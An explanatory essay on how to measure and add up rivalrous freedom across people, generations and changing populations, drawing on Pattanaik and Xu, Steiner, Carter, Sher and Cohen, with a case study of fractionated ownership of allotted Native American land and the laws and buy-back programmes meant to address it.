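# Rivalrous freedom: counting options across people, generations and changing populations

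## Counting options and adding them up across people

In one everyday sense, freedom is how much a person can do without anyone stopping them. Much of what people can do depends on things others could also use, such as land, roads, fuel or a place in a queue. Freedom is rivalrous when one person's use of these things leaves fewer options for others. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to measure one person's freedom. Rivalry raises the question of how to add those measures up across neighbours, generations, and populations that grow or shrink. The question comes up for two people with one bicycle, heirs to a plot of land, generations that share a carbon budget, and engineers who want an AI system to widen human choice.

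### Options, opportunity sets and rivalry

An option is something a person can do or bring about if they choose to. A person's opportunity set is all the options open to them at one time. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, follows the usual convention that the options in a set exclude one another. For example, swimming only, reading only, and doing both in turn are three separate options for a free afternoon.

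A specific freedom is the freedom to do one named thing, such as going to the park. Overall freedom is how much freedom a person has across all their specific freedoms. Some philosophers doubt that overall freedom is worth measuring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls read calls for equal or maximal liberty as shorthand for a list of particular liberties that matter for other reasons. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, replies that such a list still requires adding up freedoms. A group that may meet only for five minutes a year on a mountain peak is free to assemble, but it does not have freedom of assembly, which requires a reasonable number and variety of times and places to meet.

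Garnett also gives an everyday example of rivalry, in which two groups cannot assemble in the same place at the same time because bodies take up room. Options are rivalrous when one person's having or using them leaves others with fewer, and jointly exercisable (philosophers say "compossible") when people can use all of them together. Suppose a choir and a chess club both want the town square at noon on Saturday. Either group can have the square if the other stays away, but the two options are not jointly exercisable. On Garnett's view, neither group lacks freedom of assembly as a result, because that freedom requires only enough places and times, and other squares and Saturdays remain. Rivalry over a single option becomes rivalry over a whole type of freedom when such substitutes run short.

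Rivalry also makes it harder to say what belongs in an opportunity set. For example, it is unclear whether the chess club has the option of using the square. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, settles this by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, so a person's set contains the outcomes they can reach given what the others actually do. A person's freedom then depends on other people's conduct as well as on the rules. If the chess club never tries to use the square on Saturdays, the choir is as free to use it then as if it owned the square.

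### Three ways to measure one person's freedom

People readily call one person freer than another but hesitate when they ask themselves on what grounds. In *How Free*, Steiner (1983) asked whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians has more liberty than someone in a comfortable modern prison.

The simplest answer is to count options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little it takes to force that answer. They placed three conditions (axioms) on any ranking of opportunity sets by the freedom they offer. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give them with a full proof:

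- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets that both lack it does not change how they rank against each other.

Suppose also that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that meets all these conditions is the one by number of options, a principle Pattanaik and Xu themselves called "naive". The proof starts with the smallest sets and works up. Take four ways of getting to work: walking, the bus, the tram and the ferry. Walking alone ties with the bus alone, so adding the tram to each makes {walk, tram} tie with {bus, tram}. The tram alone ties with the ferry alone, so adding the bus to each makes {bus, tram} tie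 with {bus, ferry}. By transitivity, {walk, tram} ties with {bus, ferry}, though the two sets have no option in common. The same steps show that every pair ties with every other pair, and then that every triple ties with every other triple. Larger sets rank higher because {walk, bus} beats {walk}. Adding the tram to both makes {walk, bus, tram} beat {walk, tram}, and since sets of equal size tie, any three options beat any two.

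The economist Amartya Sen attacked the condition that all one-option sets offer equal freedom. He found it absurd to say that someone whose only option is to hop home on one leg is as free as someone whose only option is to walk home normally, when both would rather walk. One repair is to count an added option only if some reasonable person might prefer it to everything already in the set. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik report a short proof by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden that this repair is inconsistent with the condition Sen disliked. Under the repair, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, but adding hopping to {walk} does not. So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} and exactly as much as {walk}, which means that {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}. Cote keeps the condition and holds that the quality of options affects the value of a person's freedom, not its amount. This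 reply suits a measure of quantity better, but it leaves open whether anyone should care about the quantity.

Steiner's own measure brings in what a person is unfree to do. If F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U the number that other people prevent, the person's freedom is

F / (F + U).

Suppose that Blue is free to do 30 things and others stop him from doing 10, so his ratio is 0.75. Red is free to do 60 things and others stop her from doing 60, so her ratio is 0.5. Red is freer by the count of options, but Blue is freer by the ratio. Only obstacles that come from other people add to U, so a neighbour's locked gate counts and a snowdrift across the door does not. Applying this distinction between generations takes some care, because a shortage can come from nature or from what earlier people used up.

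The standard objection to the ratio, which applies equally to plain counting, is that nobody knows how to count actions. Garnett quotes Isaiah Berlin's remark that possibilities of action "are not discrete entities like apples", and Onora O'Neill's sharper version. She argues that the liberty to seek public office divides into the liberty to run for mayor, for the council, for the school board and so on, and that a fine enough division makes any list of liberties as long as any other.

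Ian Carter, whose book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) is the fullest defence of the ratio, replies by measuring actions in physical terms. As Cote explains it, Carter treats each action as a bodily movement, divides space and time into a grid of small units, and weights each movement by how much of the grid it and its foreseeable consequences would fill. If one person's clap can start an avalanche and another's cannot, the clap gives the first person more freedom, in proportion to the ground the snow would cover. When two actions would lead to the same events, such as firing a gun with the left or right hand, Carter counts the overlap only once. The result is a number on an absolute scale, which Carter wants partly so that he can add up freedom across a society and see how equally people share it.

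Cote objects that the method is close to unusable for particular kinds of freedom. To compare two people's freedom of speech, someone would have to estimate the movements and physical consequences of every utterance each of them could make. Carter suggests stand-ins, such as the market value of what a person owns, but wealth is at best a rough guide to overall freedom and gives no separate figure for speech.

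A third approach weights options by their value or their variety. Sher builds on a measure by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, which assigns a value to each attribute that matters and scores a set of options by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one option has. If speed is worth 3 and cheapness 2, a fast train and a cheap bus together score 5. A second cheap bus adds nothing to that score, although it would raise a simple count of options by one.

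Reallocation alone can then raise everyone's score. If one person has two cheap buses and another has two fast trains, swapping a bus for a train raises their scores from 2 and 3 to 5 each, although each person still has two options. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik describe a model of scarce options by Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy that rules out such gains, because one of its axioms is that reshuffling options among people cannot make everyone freer. Together with the requirement that a larger set always beats any smaller set inside it, that axiom implies that each option has a fixed weight and that a person's freedom increases with the sum of the weights, regardless of how varied the options are.

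The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether overall freedom adds anything to the claim that people should have the valuable freedoms, if we give options more weight because they are more valuable on other grounds. Measuring the variety of options seems more neutral but has formal problems. Cote reports Martin van Hees's result that, with four or more options, no transitive ranking can always favour adding whichever option differs more from its nearest neighbour in the set.

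### Bits of choice

Choice can be measured in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. One option is 0 bits, 2 are 1 bit, 8 are 3 bits and 1,024 are 10 bits. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from 1 option to 2 counts for as much as going from 512 to 1,024. AI researchers use the same unit for empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next.

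For one person, bits and counts always agree on which of two sets is larger. They can disagree as soon as there are two people to add up:

| Distribution | First person | Second person | Total options | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1,024 options | 1 option | 1,025 | 10 |
| Equal | 64 options | 64 options | 128 | 12 |

The unequal distribution has far more total freedom if we count options, but the equal one has more if we measure in bits. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem can't tell us which unit to use, because it ranks only one person's opportunity sets, and both units give the same ranking. Anyone who adds up freedom across people has to choose a unit on other grounds, and bits already favour people with few options.

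Rivalry complicates the sum further. The choir and the chess club each have two options, using the square or staying home, but they can't both use the square. While both are at home, either could take the square, so each has 1 bit and the total is 2 bits. A total of 2 bits corresponds to four combinations of choices, but only three are possible here, which amount to about 1.58 bits. Once the choir is in the square, Sher's way of fixing the opportunity set leaves the choir with 1 bit, since it could still go home, and the club with none, so the choir's use of an option has reduced the total to 1 bit.

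### Freedom as unprevented action and freedom as right

All the measures so far count a person as free to do something if nobody would stop them, whether or not they ought to do it. By this definition, property limits freedom as well as protecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot afford a jacket. If they try to take it without paying, the shopkeeper or the police are likely to stop them, and many theorists count that as a loss of freedom even if the shopkeeper is in the right.

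A second usage confines freedom to what a person has a right to do. John Locke insisted that liberty is not "licence", and the libertarians Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard adopted definitions with similar moral content. Defining freedom this way removes some of the rivalry. If the council has given the choir a valid permit, the chess club never had a right to the square that Saturday, and keeping it out takes away none of its freedom. Some rivalry remains, because several people can have a right to use the same common land. The definition also does not settle who should have received the permit, and a good answer must consider what each group could otherwise have done.

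In the cases that follow, freedom therefore means unprevented action. Saying that one person's choice reduces another's freedom in this sense does not imply that anyone did wrong.

### Rules for adding up

Four rules turn measures of individual freedom into a ranking of outcomes:

- The total rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's freedom.
- The average rule ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people.
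- The worst-off-first rule ranks them by the freedom of the least free person, and breaks ties by looking at the next least free.
- The critical-level rule sums each person's freedom above a fixed level, so that a new person adds value only by exceeding it.

The total, average and critical-level rules always give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed, but they can give different rankings when it changes. Any of the three can also include inequality aversion, which means giving more weight to gains in freedom for people who are less free. None of these rules can rank anything without a counted population, the list of people whose freedom goes into the calculation.

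## One bicycle and one exit: must one person's freedom cost another's?

Freedom can be rivalrous only when at least two people are counted. Suppose Nina and Paul have one bicycle between them for two hours, and only one can ride at a time. A plan is a choice, for each hour, of whether to ride. If Nina owns the bicycle and never lends it, she has four plans: to ride in both hours, only the first, only the second, or neither. Paul has one plan, which is not to ride at all. If they agree to take one hour each, they each have two plans, because each can choose whether to ride in their own hour.

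With no rule, the bicycle can go to Nina, Paul or nobody in each hour, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 possible outcomes. That is more than either rule allows, but neither Nina nor Paul can be sure of riding, because the other may get to the shed first. How much freedom they have depends on whether we count only what each can be sure of, or hold the other person's behaviour fixed, as Sher does.

| Arrangement | Nina's plans | Paul's plans | Total plans | Total bits |
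|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina owns the bicycle | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| One hour each | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| No rule, counting only what each can be sure of | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No rule, and both happen to stay at home | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

### Steiner's claim that liberty only changes hands

Hillel Steiner, who proposed the ratio of free to prevented actions, also argued that a society can neither gain nor lose liberty as a whole, and that a change in its laws only moves liberty from some people to others. Everything a person does takes up things such as a place to stand, a tool or a stretch of time. On Steiner's account, people are free to act if they possess those things, or would possess them if they chose to act. Two people cannot both possess the same thing at the same time, so when Nina gets the bicycle for an hour, she gains freedom that Paul loses. In *How Free*, Steiner quotes a similar remark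 by Karl Marx from 1842, that freedom of the press does exist in a country with censorship, but the government has it.

We can test the claim on the first two rows of the table. Going from ownership to the timetable reduces the total number of plans from 5 to 4, so by that count some liberty has disappeared, but the total in bits stays at 2. Over an eight-hour day, sole ownership gives 256 + 1 = 257 plans and an even split gives 16 + 16 = 32, but both come to 8 bits. Each hour that someone controls doubles that person's plans and so adds one bit, which makes the total in bits equal to the number of hours that somebody controls. Steiner's ratio also gives a constant sum if we apply it only to the two rides. Nina scores 1 and Paul 0 under ownership, and each scores ½ under the timetable.

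The claim therefore holds in bits, but only because this example makes every hour worth the same to everyone, whatever happens in the other hour. It can fail if the example changes slightly. If a trip to the coast takes both hours, an owner of both hours has five plans instead of four, or about 2.32 bits, while the timetable still gives 2 bits in total because neither person can reach the coast. If Paul never learned to ride, giving him an hour takes a bit from Nina without giving him any option he can use.

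### How rules, coordination and new techniques add options

Michael Taylor, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer rejected Steiner's claim. Between them, they argued that rules, coordination and new techniques can create options that several people can exercise at once, so one person can gain freedom without another losing it. In *The Quality of Freedom*, Kramer set out to measure the aggregate freedom of whole societies as well as each person's overall freedom, which would be much less useful if the aggregate never changed.

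New techniques are the easiest case. If someone fits a second saddle and pair of pedals to the bicycle, Nina and Paul can ride at the same time, as long as they want to go the same way. Each then has four plans whatever the other does, so all sixteen combinations of their plans are possible. The total is 4 bits, all assured, whereas the old bicycle allowed at most 2 assured bits.

Coordination adds options that nobody could get by dividing things up. Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, gives the example of Tim, who can dance in an ice-skating formation only if the other skaters join in. If the rink gave each skater an hour alone, none of them would have that option. Rules can also add options. Without a rule, neither Nina nor Paul could count on a ride. The timetable gives each of them a ride that the other cannot take.

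Carter's more general diagnosis is that he thinks Steiner confused the number of actions a world can contain with the number of freedoms it can contain. With one bicycle, there can be at most one ride in the first hour, but there can be two freedoms to ride. If both people are at home and neither would get in the other's way, Nina would get the bicycle if she went for it, and so would Paul if he did. This is the last row of the table, with 4 bits. Each hour in which one of them rides takes one bit from the other, so the total drops to 3 bits if Nina rides for an hour and Paul stays in, and to 2 if they use the bicycle for both hours. Steiner could object that both freedoms cannot be real, because if both people tried to ride, one would fail. But this shows only that they could not both ride. Whether each could ride depends on what the other would do.

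In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, Carter and Kramer (2008) hold that other people's dispositions, as well as their conduct, can make a person unfree. Dispositions matter a great deal when there is no rule. If Nina is reading indoors but would run out and seize the handlebars as soon as Paul touched them, Paul is unfree to ride, even though nobody has done anything to him yet.

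### Sharing when everyone reacts to everyone else

People also adjust to what they expect of each other, which makes shared things hard to score. Sher describes the problem as circular. My freedom depends partly on your choices, your choices depend partly on your freedom, and your freedom depends on what I do. He deals with it as game theorists do, by asking what behaviour would emerge, given the rules and everyone's preferences and beliefs. He then holds that behaviour fixed to find each person's opportunity set, which he calls their "equilibrium menu". Sher circulated this model as a draft in February 2015, and the *Economic Journal* published his paper under the same title in 2018.

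Sher's illustration is also a bicycle. Someone who owns it can go anywhere it reaches. Someone who shares it with a community finds it missing one time in three, so Sher treats each destination as a lottery, with a two-thirds chance of getting there and a one-third chance of staying at home. In one version, somebody else wants to ride at the same moment only one time in six, but the bicycle is missing more often because people who think they might want it soon keep it in their rooms. If the community could stop this hoarding, everyone's chance of finding the bicycle would rise from two-thirds to five-sixths. They would lose the option of keeping it in their rooms, but nobody would have to buy a second bicycle.

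Sher values such menus by assuming that a given rise in probability adds the same amount of value whatever the starting probability. If being able to reach the market is worth 6 when it is certain, it is worth 4 at a probability of two-thirds and 5 at five-sixths. Two people who share the bicycle then have a total of 8 with hoarding, or 10 without it, compared with 6 if one of them owns the bicycle and never lends it. These totals depend on when people want to ride. If everyone wants the bicycle at eight in the morning, sharing supports very little freedom. If they rarely want it at the same time, Sher notes, it is almost as if each had their own.

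Sher also needs to say what an option is worth to someone who will never use it. He gives a menu an option value, which comes from the chance that the person will want something on it, and an access value, which comes from simply having certain things open to them. Ann, in his example, is so loyal that she would never criticise the government. Taking away her freedom to criticise it doesn't reduce her option value, but many people would still think it wrong. Sher proves that, under certain conditions, the overall value must be a weighted average of the two, though choosing the weight remains a value judgement. In the timetable, if Paul never wants to ride, an evaluator who cares only about option value will give his hour to Nina, while one who also cares about access may let him keep it.

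Some formal models of freedom leave out behaviour. They use effectivity functions, which list what each person or group can bring about no matter what the others do, and so depend only on the rules. Applied to the bicycle, they give the third row of the table, where having no rule is worth nothing to anyone. That value seems too low for two considerate neighbours who almost never clash. Sher's approach has the opposite weakness, since it counts in full a freedom that lasts only as long as the neighbours stay considerate. He also cites a measure by Hendrik Rommeswinkel that depends on what players in a game actually choose. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

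### Cohen's locked room

In the last row of the table, each of two people is free to do something that they cannot both do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen based an argument about capitalism on this difference between what each person is free to do and what all are free to do together. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he imagined ten people in a room with one heavy key and one locked door. Whoever picks up the key can open the door and leave, but the door opens only far enough for one person, and nobody left inside can open it again. As it happens, no one tries to leave.

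Each of the ten is free to leave, because nobody would stop them. But each has this freedom only if the others do not use theirs, and the ten cannot all leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. A group suffers from it when its members cannot all perform a certain type of action, and the smaller the share who can, the worse it is.

The room stands for the working class. Cohen accepted that a worker can escape it, for example by opening a small shop. When George Brenkert challenged this, Cohen (1985) defended it again in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, arguing that there are more routes out than workers trying to take them. Any one worker is therefore free to leave, but workers as a class are not, because there are far too few routes for all of them. On this view, defenders of capitalism who point to each worker's chance of moving up leave out this collective lack of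 freedom.

Cohen's notion of collective unfreedom seems to apply almost everywhere. He himself considered a hotel with a hundred guests and a coach trip for the first forty who apply, where only thirty want to go. It sounds odd to call these guests unfree. Cohen replied that it would sound right if all hundred wanted to go, and that not wanting to do something makes people no less unfree to do it, though it gives them less reason to mind. John Gray raised a similar objection using the telephone system. Subscribers can't all make calls at the same time, yet nobody supposes that telephones make them unfree. Cohen can grant that this collective unfreedom usually does no harm. He held that it turns into individual unfreedom once enough people use the freedoms they have, and on most days too few people make calls for that to happen.

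Other critics question whether groups should be called unfree. As Schmidt reports, Frank Hindriks would apply the word only to groups that can make decisions as a group, which ten strangers in a room cannot. Schmidt worries about which groups to include. A worker belongs to a class, perhaps to a church, and to the set of people who share her surname, so we need a way to decide which groups' collective unfreedom counts. Carter argues that whatever is true in Cohen's claims can be restated as claims about the unfreedom of individuals.

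### Two prisons with the same sum

A sum of individual freedoms may not reflect the lock on Cohen's room. Schmidt compares that room with a second one in which the prisoners can leave one after another until it is empty. No one actually leaves either room, but each prisoner is free to, so adding up their freedoms seems to give the same total for both, although the second room is plainly better.

One remedy is to say that a person is free to leave only if everyone else could leave too. Nobody in Cohen's room is then free to leave, which gives the right ranking. But the remedy fails on Gray's example, because it implies that nobody is free to make a telephone call either.

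Kramer looks instead at what a prisoner's departure would do to the others. Like Carter, he measures overall freedom by the combinations of things a person can do. A gunman who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either, but takes away the freedom to keep both. A prisoner who moves from the open room to Cohen's room can no longer leave without trapping anyone, but gains the freedom to leave and trap nine people. If combinations are only counted, the loss and the gain may cancel out. But Kramer also weights freedoms by quality, and the lost combination is better, so the prisoner is less free after the move.

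Schmidt responds with another prison example. Nine prisoners are guilty and one is innocent. If anyone leaves, the guilty who remain serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner, if still inside, is locked up for life. The innocent prisoner must wait two hours before going to the door. Leaving after that would wrong nobody, so under Kramer's weighting no freedom is missing. Yet for those two hours, whether the innocent prisoner is locked up for life depends on what the other nine decide.

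Schmidt thinks this dependence is itself a loss of freedom. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, people are less free to the extent that others have uncontrolled power over their choices, even if nobody uses it. A friend has the power to turn up at my house, but I can shut the door, ask her to leave, or call the police afterwards. A prisoner in Cohen's room can control the others' power only by leaving first, which would lock nine people in for good. A telephone subscriber has almost no power over any other subscriber, so Gray's example is not a problem for this view. The same idea explains why Paul might prefer the timetable to having no rule and relying on Nina to be easy-going. The timetable halves the total in bits, but it gives him an hour that does not depend on her mood.

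Liberals such as Carter and Kramer reply that power over others reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Schmidt denies that the two always go together, and the innocent prisoner's wait gives him some support. But he does not provide a unit for measuring domination. His account can rank the two prisons, but it does not determine how many extra exits would make up for an extra prisoner.

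Counting joint outcomes distinguishes the open room from Cohen's. In the open room, ten people can stay or leave in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, which is 10 bits. Cohen's room allows only 11, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, and that is about 3.5 bits. Adding up each prisoner's own bits gives 10 for both rooms. The joint count also works fairly well for telephones. If any five or fewer of ten subscribers can call at once, 638 of the 1,024 combinations are possible, or 9.3 bits, so the system looks only slightly restrictive. But Nina and Paul have 9 joint outcomes with no rule and only 4 under either rule, although without a rule neither can rely on riding. The count also doesn't show which of them has the freedom, which we would need to know to apply any rule that favours the worst off.

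### More prisoners, still one exit

The sum of individual freedoms is even less informative when the number of people changes. Ten people in Cohen's room have ten freedoms to leave and a hundred people have a hundred, but in both cases only one person can get out. If nothing else counted, the total rule would favour a fuller room, and the average rule would be indifferent, because each person has one freedom to leave either way. When someone uses the exit, everyone left inside loses that freedom at once, so more people lose it in the fuller room.

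These figures depend on Cohen's stipulation that nobody leaves. Carter's measure gives more weight to freedoms that a person is more likely to have. Schmidt points out that this weighting makes no difference if everyone is certain to stay, but does if there is some chance that people will leave. Suppose each prisoner has an independent 5 per cent chance of trying to leave during the day. A prisoner who waits until evening can leave only if none of the others has tried. With ten people in the room, the chance that none of the others has tried is 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

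| People in the room | Chance that each finds the exit open | Sum of those chances | People who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 38% | 7.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 14% | 5.4 | 1 |

The sum now rises until there are about twenty people in the room and then falls, because each newcomer adds one more person who might get out but lowers everyone else's chance of finding the door open. The average falls from the start. On these numbers, the best room under the total rule holds about twenty prisoners, and that chance is little more than one in three for each of them.

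## Inherited land with hundreds of owners: a fixed resource and a growing population

In Cohen's room, each new prisoner is one more rival for the exit. When people own land together, a new owner can reduce the others' freedom in a different way, by becoming someone whose permission they need. This has happened on a large scale on Native American reservations in the United States, where hundreds of people may own one field and none of them can do much with it.

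### How one owner became hundreds

Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the US government began dividing tribal reservations into parcels, called allotments, for individual members. The Department of Justice's *Donald P. Hodel, Secretary of the Interior, Appellant v. Mary Irving* (1985), a filing defending a later law meant to repair the system, describes how allotment worked. A member typically received 160, 80 or 40 acres, depending on age, marital status and the type of land. The United States held each parcel in trust for 25 years, or longer if the president chose, to keep it free of tax and stop the owner from selling it unwisely. Congress ended allotment in 1934 but extended the trusts indefinitely.

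Many owners died while their land was still in trust. The land then passed to their heirs under state law, and until 1910 owners could not choose different heirs by making a will. Each heir received an undivided share, meaning a fraction of the whole parcel rather than a separate piece of it. When an heir died, that share split again, a process known as fractionation. By 1960, half of the roughly 12 million acres of allotted land had more than one owner, and half of that shared land had more than six. One parcel in South Dakota had nearly 1,150 owners in 2022, according to *Many American Indian and Alaska Native Families Wait Years*, an article by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

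Fractionation can happen without population growth, though growth speeds it up. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has one allotment each. Every couple has two children, who inherit equal shares of both parents' land, and no relatives marry. The next generation also has 1,000 people, but each allotment now has two owners, and each person owns half of two allotments. After five rounds of inheritance, each allotment has 32 owners. The total acreage and the average per person haven't changed, but nobody has a parcel they can use as they like. If every couple had three children instead, the population would be about seven and a half times as large after five rounds, and each allotment would have 243 owners.

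### A shortage made by law

The supply of land is fixed, but these families have so little of it because of law and policy. After tribal members received their allotments, the government opened the remaining reservation land to non-Indian settlers. In *Examining the Opportunities and Challenges of Land Consolidation in Indian Country*, his testimony to Congress as director of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, LaCounte (2024) said that allotment took about 90 million acres from tribes. Non-Indians bought most of it in forced sales. Fractionated ownership now affects nearly 5.6 million acres, about one-sixteenth of the area tribes lost.

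The law also increased the number of owners. The 1887 Act displaced the tribes' power to regulate inheritance, so a tribe could not, for example, require each parcel to pass to a single heir. The trust then made it harder for heirs to sell or exchange their shares, because any transfer needed federal consent.

Much of this shortage therefore counts as unfreedom on Steiner's measure, unlike a shortage caused by drought or poor soil. If we ask only how the heirs should share today's parcels, we leave out the largest loss, which happened before most of the heirs were born.

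### Why options shrink faster than shares

Each co-owner may use the land without the others' permission, in ways consistent with their rights. Trespass law does not apply between co-owners, so they may struggle to stop one who exceeds those limits. But many valuable uses, such as leasing the whole parcel to a rancher, need other owners' consent. If all owners must agree, any one of them can block the lease.

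The legal scholar Michael Heller described this kind of resource as an "anticommons" in 1998. People tend to underuse an anticommons because too many of them can keep each other out, whereas they tend to overuse a commons because nobody can keep the others out.

Suppose a rancher offers to lease a 160-acre parcel that Ada and others own in equal shares. Each of the other owners independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing.

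| Owners | Ada's share | Chance of a lease if Ada agrees and all must consent | Chance if Ada agrees and more than half must consent | Chance if Ada objects and more than half must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 acres | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 16 acres | 39% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 1.6 acres | 0.003% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Going from two owners to a hundred divides Ada's share by 50. If every owner must agree to a lease, it also divides her chance of leasing the land by about 30,000, even though each of the other owners is still very likely to agree. An owner who has moved away without leaving an address blocks a lease just as a hostile owner does.

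Requiring only majority consent makes the lease much more likely to go ahead, but it gives Ada less say. With ten owners, her decision changes the result less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent under unanimity. But she is almost certain to get a tenth of the rent, which may give her options elsewhere. If she wanted to keep the field as her grandfather left it, the rent may be poor compensation.

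These figures depend on most owners wanting the lease. If most opposed it, majority consent would usually protect Ada's wish to keep the field as it is. In practice, a great deal of land appears to go unused. LaCounte reported that about 64 per cent of the 100,978 fractionated tracts earned their individual owners nothing in the 2022 fiscal year, though these may include poor land and land that owners use themselves. He also said that many tracts are unavailable for any purpose because co-owners have difficulty getting approvals.

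### A lower threshold for more owners

Federal law now relaxes the consent requirement as the number of owners rises. The U.S. Code's *Title 25—Indians* sets these general thresholds for leases and similar agreements:

| Owners of the parcel | Shares whose owners must consent | Consents needed if shares are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 90% | All of them |
| 6 to 10 | 80% | 8 out of 10 |
| 11 to 19 | 60% | 7 out of 11 |
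| 20 or more | More than half | 11 out of 20 |

The top threshold was 100 per cent until Congress lowered it in 2004. If Ada agreed, a requirement of eight consents out of ten would raise the chance of a lease from 39 to about 95 per cent. Under the stepped thresholds, ten equal owners need eight consents but eleven need only seven, so the birth of one more heir can eventually make a parcel easier to lease.

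Each owner's consent counts in proportion to their share. If one heir has 51 per cent of a parcel and 49 others have 1 per cent each, the largest owner alone can give all the necessary consent, even if all the others object. An approved lease binds every owner, including those who refused, and each receives rent in proportion to their share.

The Secretary of the Interior must also decide that the lease is in the owners' best interest. The Secretary may sign for heirs who cannot be found, or for a dead owner whose heirs have yet to be determined. This prevents absent heirs from blocking a lease, but it gives part of the owners' choice to a government department. In 1984, a Senate committee had already listed the shift of control over rentals from owners to the Bureau of Indian Affairs among the harms of fractionation. The general thresholds do not cover coal or uranium leases, and some other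 statutes set their own thresholds.

### The escheat rule

Lower thresholds make a parcel easier to use without reducing its number of owners. Congress had tried to reduce that number with the Indian Land Consolidation Act of 1983. Under the Act, a share went to the tribe when its owner died if it made up 2 per cent or less of the parcel and had earned the owner less than $100 in the previous year. The tribe paid nothing for this transfer, called "escheat", and the owner could not prevent it by making a will. If a parcel had 100 equal owners who each earned less than $100 a year from it, every share would qualify, and the tribe would own the whole parcel once all of them had died.

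The owners kept their rent and their right to use the land for life. They could avoid escheat by buying more shares, or by giving their share to a relative or co-owner while keeping the use of it for life. The rule mainly took away their freedom to leave the share to someone at death. Tribes gained land, and the remaining co-owners had fewer owners to consult. The Department of Justice argued that heirs who lost one share would probably benefit as tribal members when other people's shares went to the tribe. That argument is weaker for an heir who has no remaining tie to the tribe or its reservation.

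Mary Irving and other potential heirs, whose relatives had owned shares of land on the Pine Ridge and Rosebud reservations, challenged the rule in court. A district court ruled against them because people have only a hope of inheriting until the owner dies. The court of appeals agreed that the heirs had no property right yet, but held that the owners had a right to decide who would receive their land. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the original rule took the dead owners' property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. More than 4,000 shares had gone to tribes under this version, which was in force for less than two years.

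Congress had already softened the rule in 1984 by letting owners leave small shares to anyone who owned part of the same parcel and by looking at income over five years. The Court struck down this version too in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997). According to The Spokesman-Review, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the amended rule "severely restricts the right of an individual to direct the descent of his property".

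The rulings protected a freedom that can reduce the freedom of later owners. A mother who leaves her share to four children gives each of them something, but she also replaces one person whose consent may matter with four. The Court had to decide whether the government could take her share without paying, not whether her freedom to leave it to them was worth more than the freedom her co-owners would lose. Programmes that paid for shares therefore remained possible.

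The 1983 Act already included an alternative that paid owners. If the owners of more than half the shares in a parcel consented, a tribe could buy all the shares at fair market value, subject to some exceptions. An owner who objected could still lose their share of the land but would be paid for it.

### Buying shares from willing sellers

The largest attempt to reduce fractionation came out of *Cobell*, a lawsuit over the government's management of trust money belonging to about 300,000 American Indians. The case settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, of which $1.9 billion went into a fund for consolidating land. According to the Department of the Interior's *Land Buy-Back Program for Tribal Nations*, the government used the fund to buy shares from willing sellers at fair market value and put them in trust for the tribes.

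The programme made offers worth $4.3 billion to 163,763 people. More than 123,000 accepted, receiving a total of $1.69 billion, and tribes gained the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres, according to the Department of the Interior's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023). The programme avoided the escheat rule's main fault because owners were paid if they sold and could keep their shares if they refused, but a refusal could still leave a parcel divided.

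Most of the affected parcels remained divided. LaCounte reported that tribes gained or increased their ownership in more than 51,000 tracts but came to own only 1,916 of them outright. Partial ownership can still make a big difference, because when a parcel has 20 or more owners, a tribe with more than half the shares may be able to supply the consent needed for a lease by itself. Where the programme made offers, the number of fractionated tracts at least half owned by a tribe more than doubled. The remaining individual owners in such tracts still receive their part of any rent, but they may no longer have enough shares to block a lease. Tribes have used the land they regained to deliver water for farming, protect oyster beds and expand schools, among other things.

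Inheritance kept creating new shares while the government was buying existing ones. The programme bought nearly 1.1 million shares, according to *Land consolidation back on the agenda for Indian Country* (2024). But the number of purchasable shares fell only from over 2.9 million to 2.4 million, according to the Navajo Nation Washington Office's *Land Buy-Back Program Closes with Considerable Success* (2023). If these figures count the same kind of share, about 600,000 new ones appeared during the programme.

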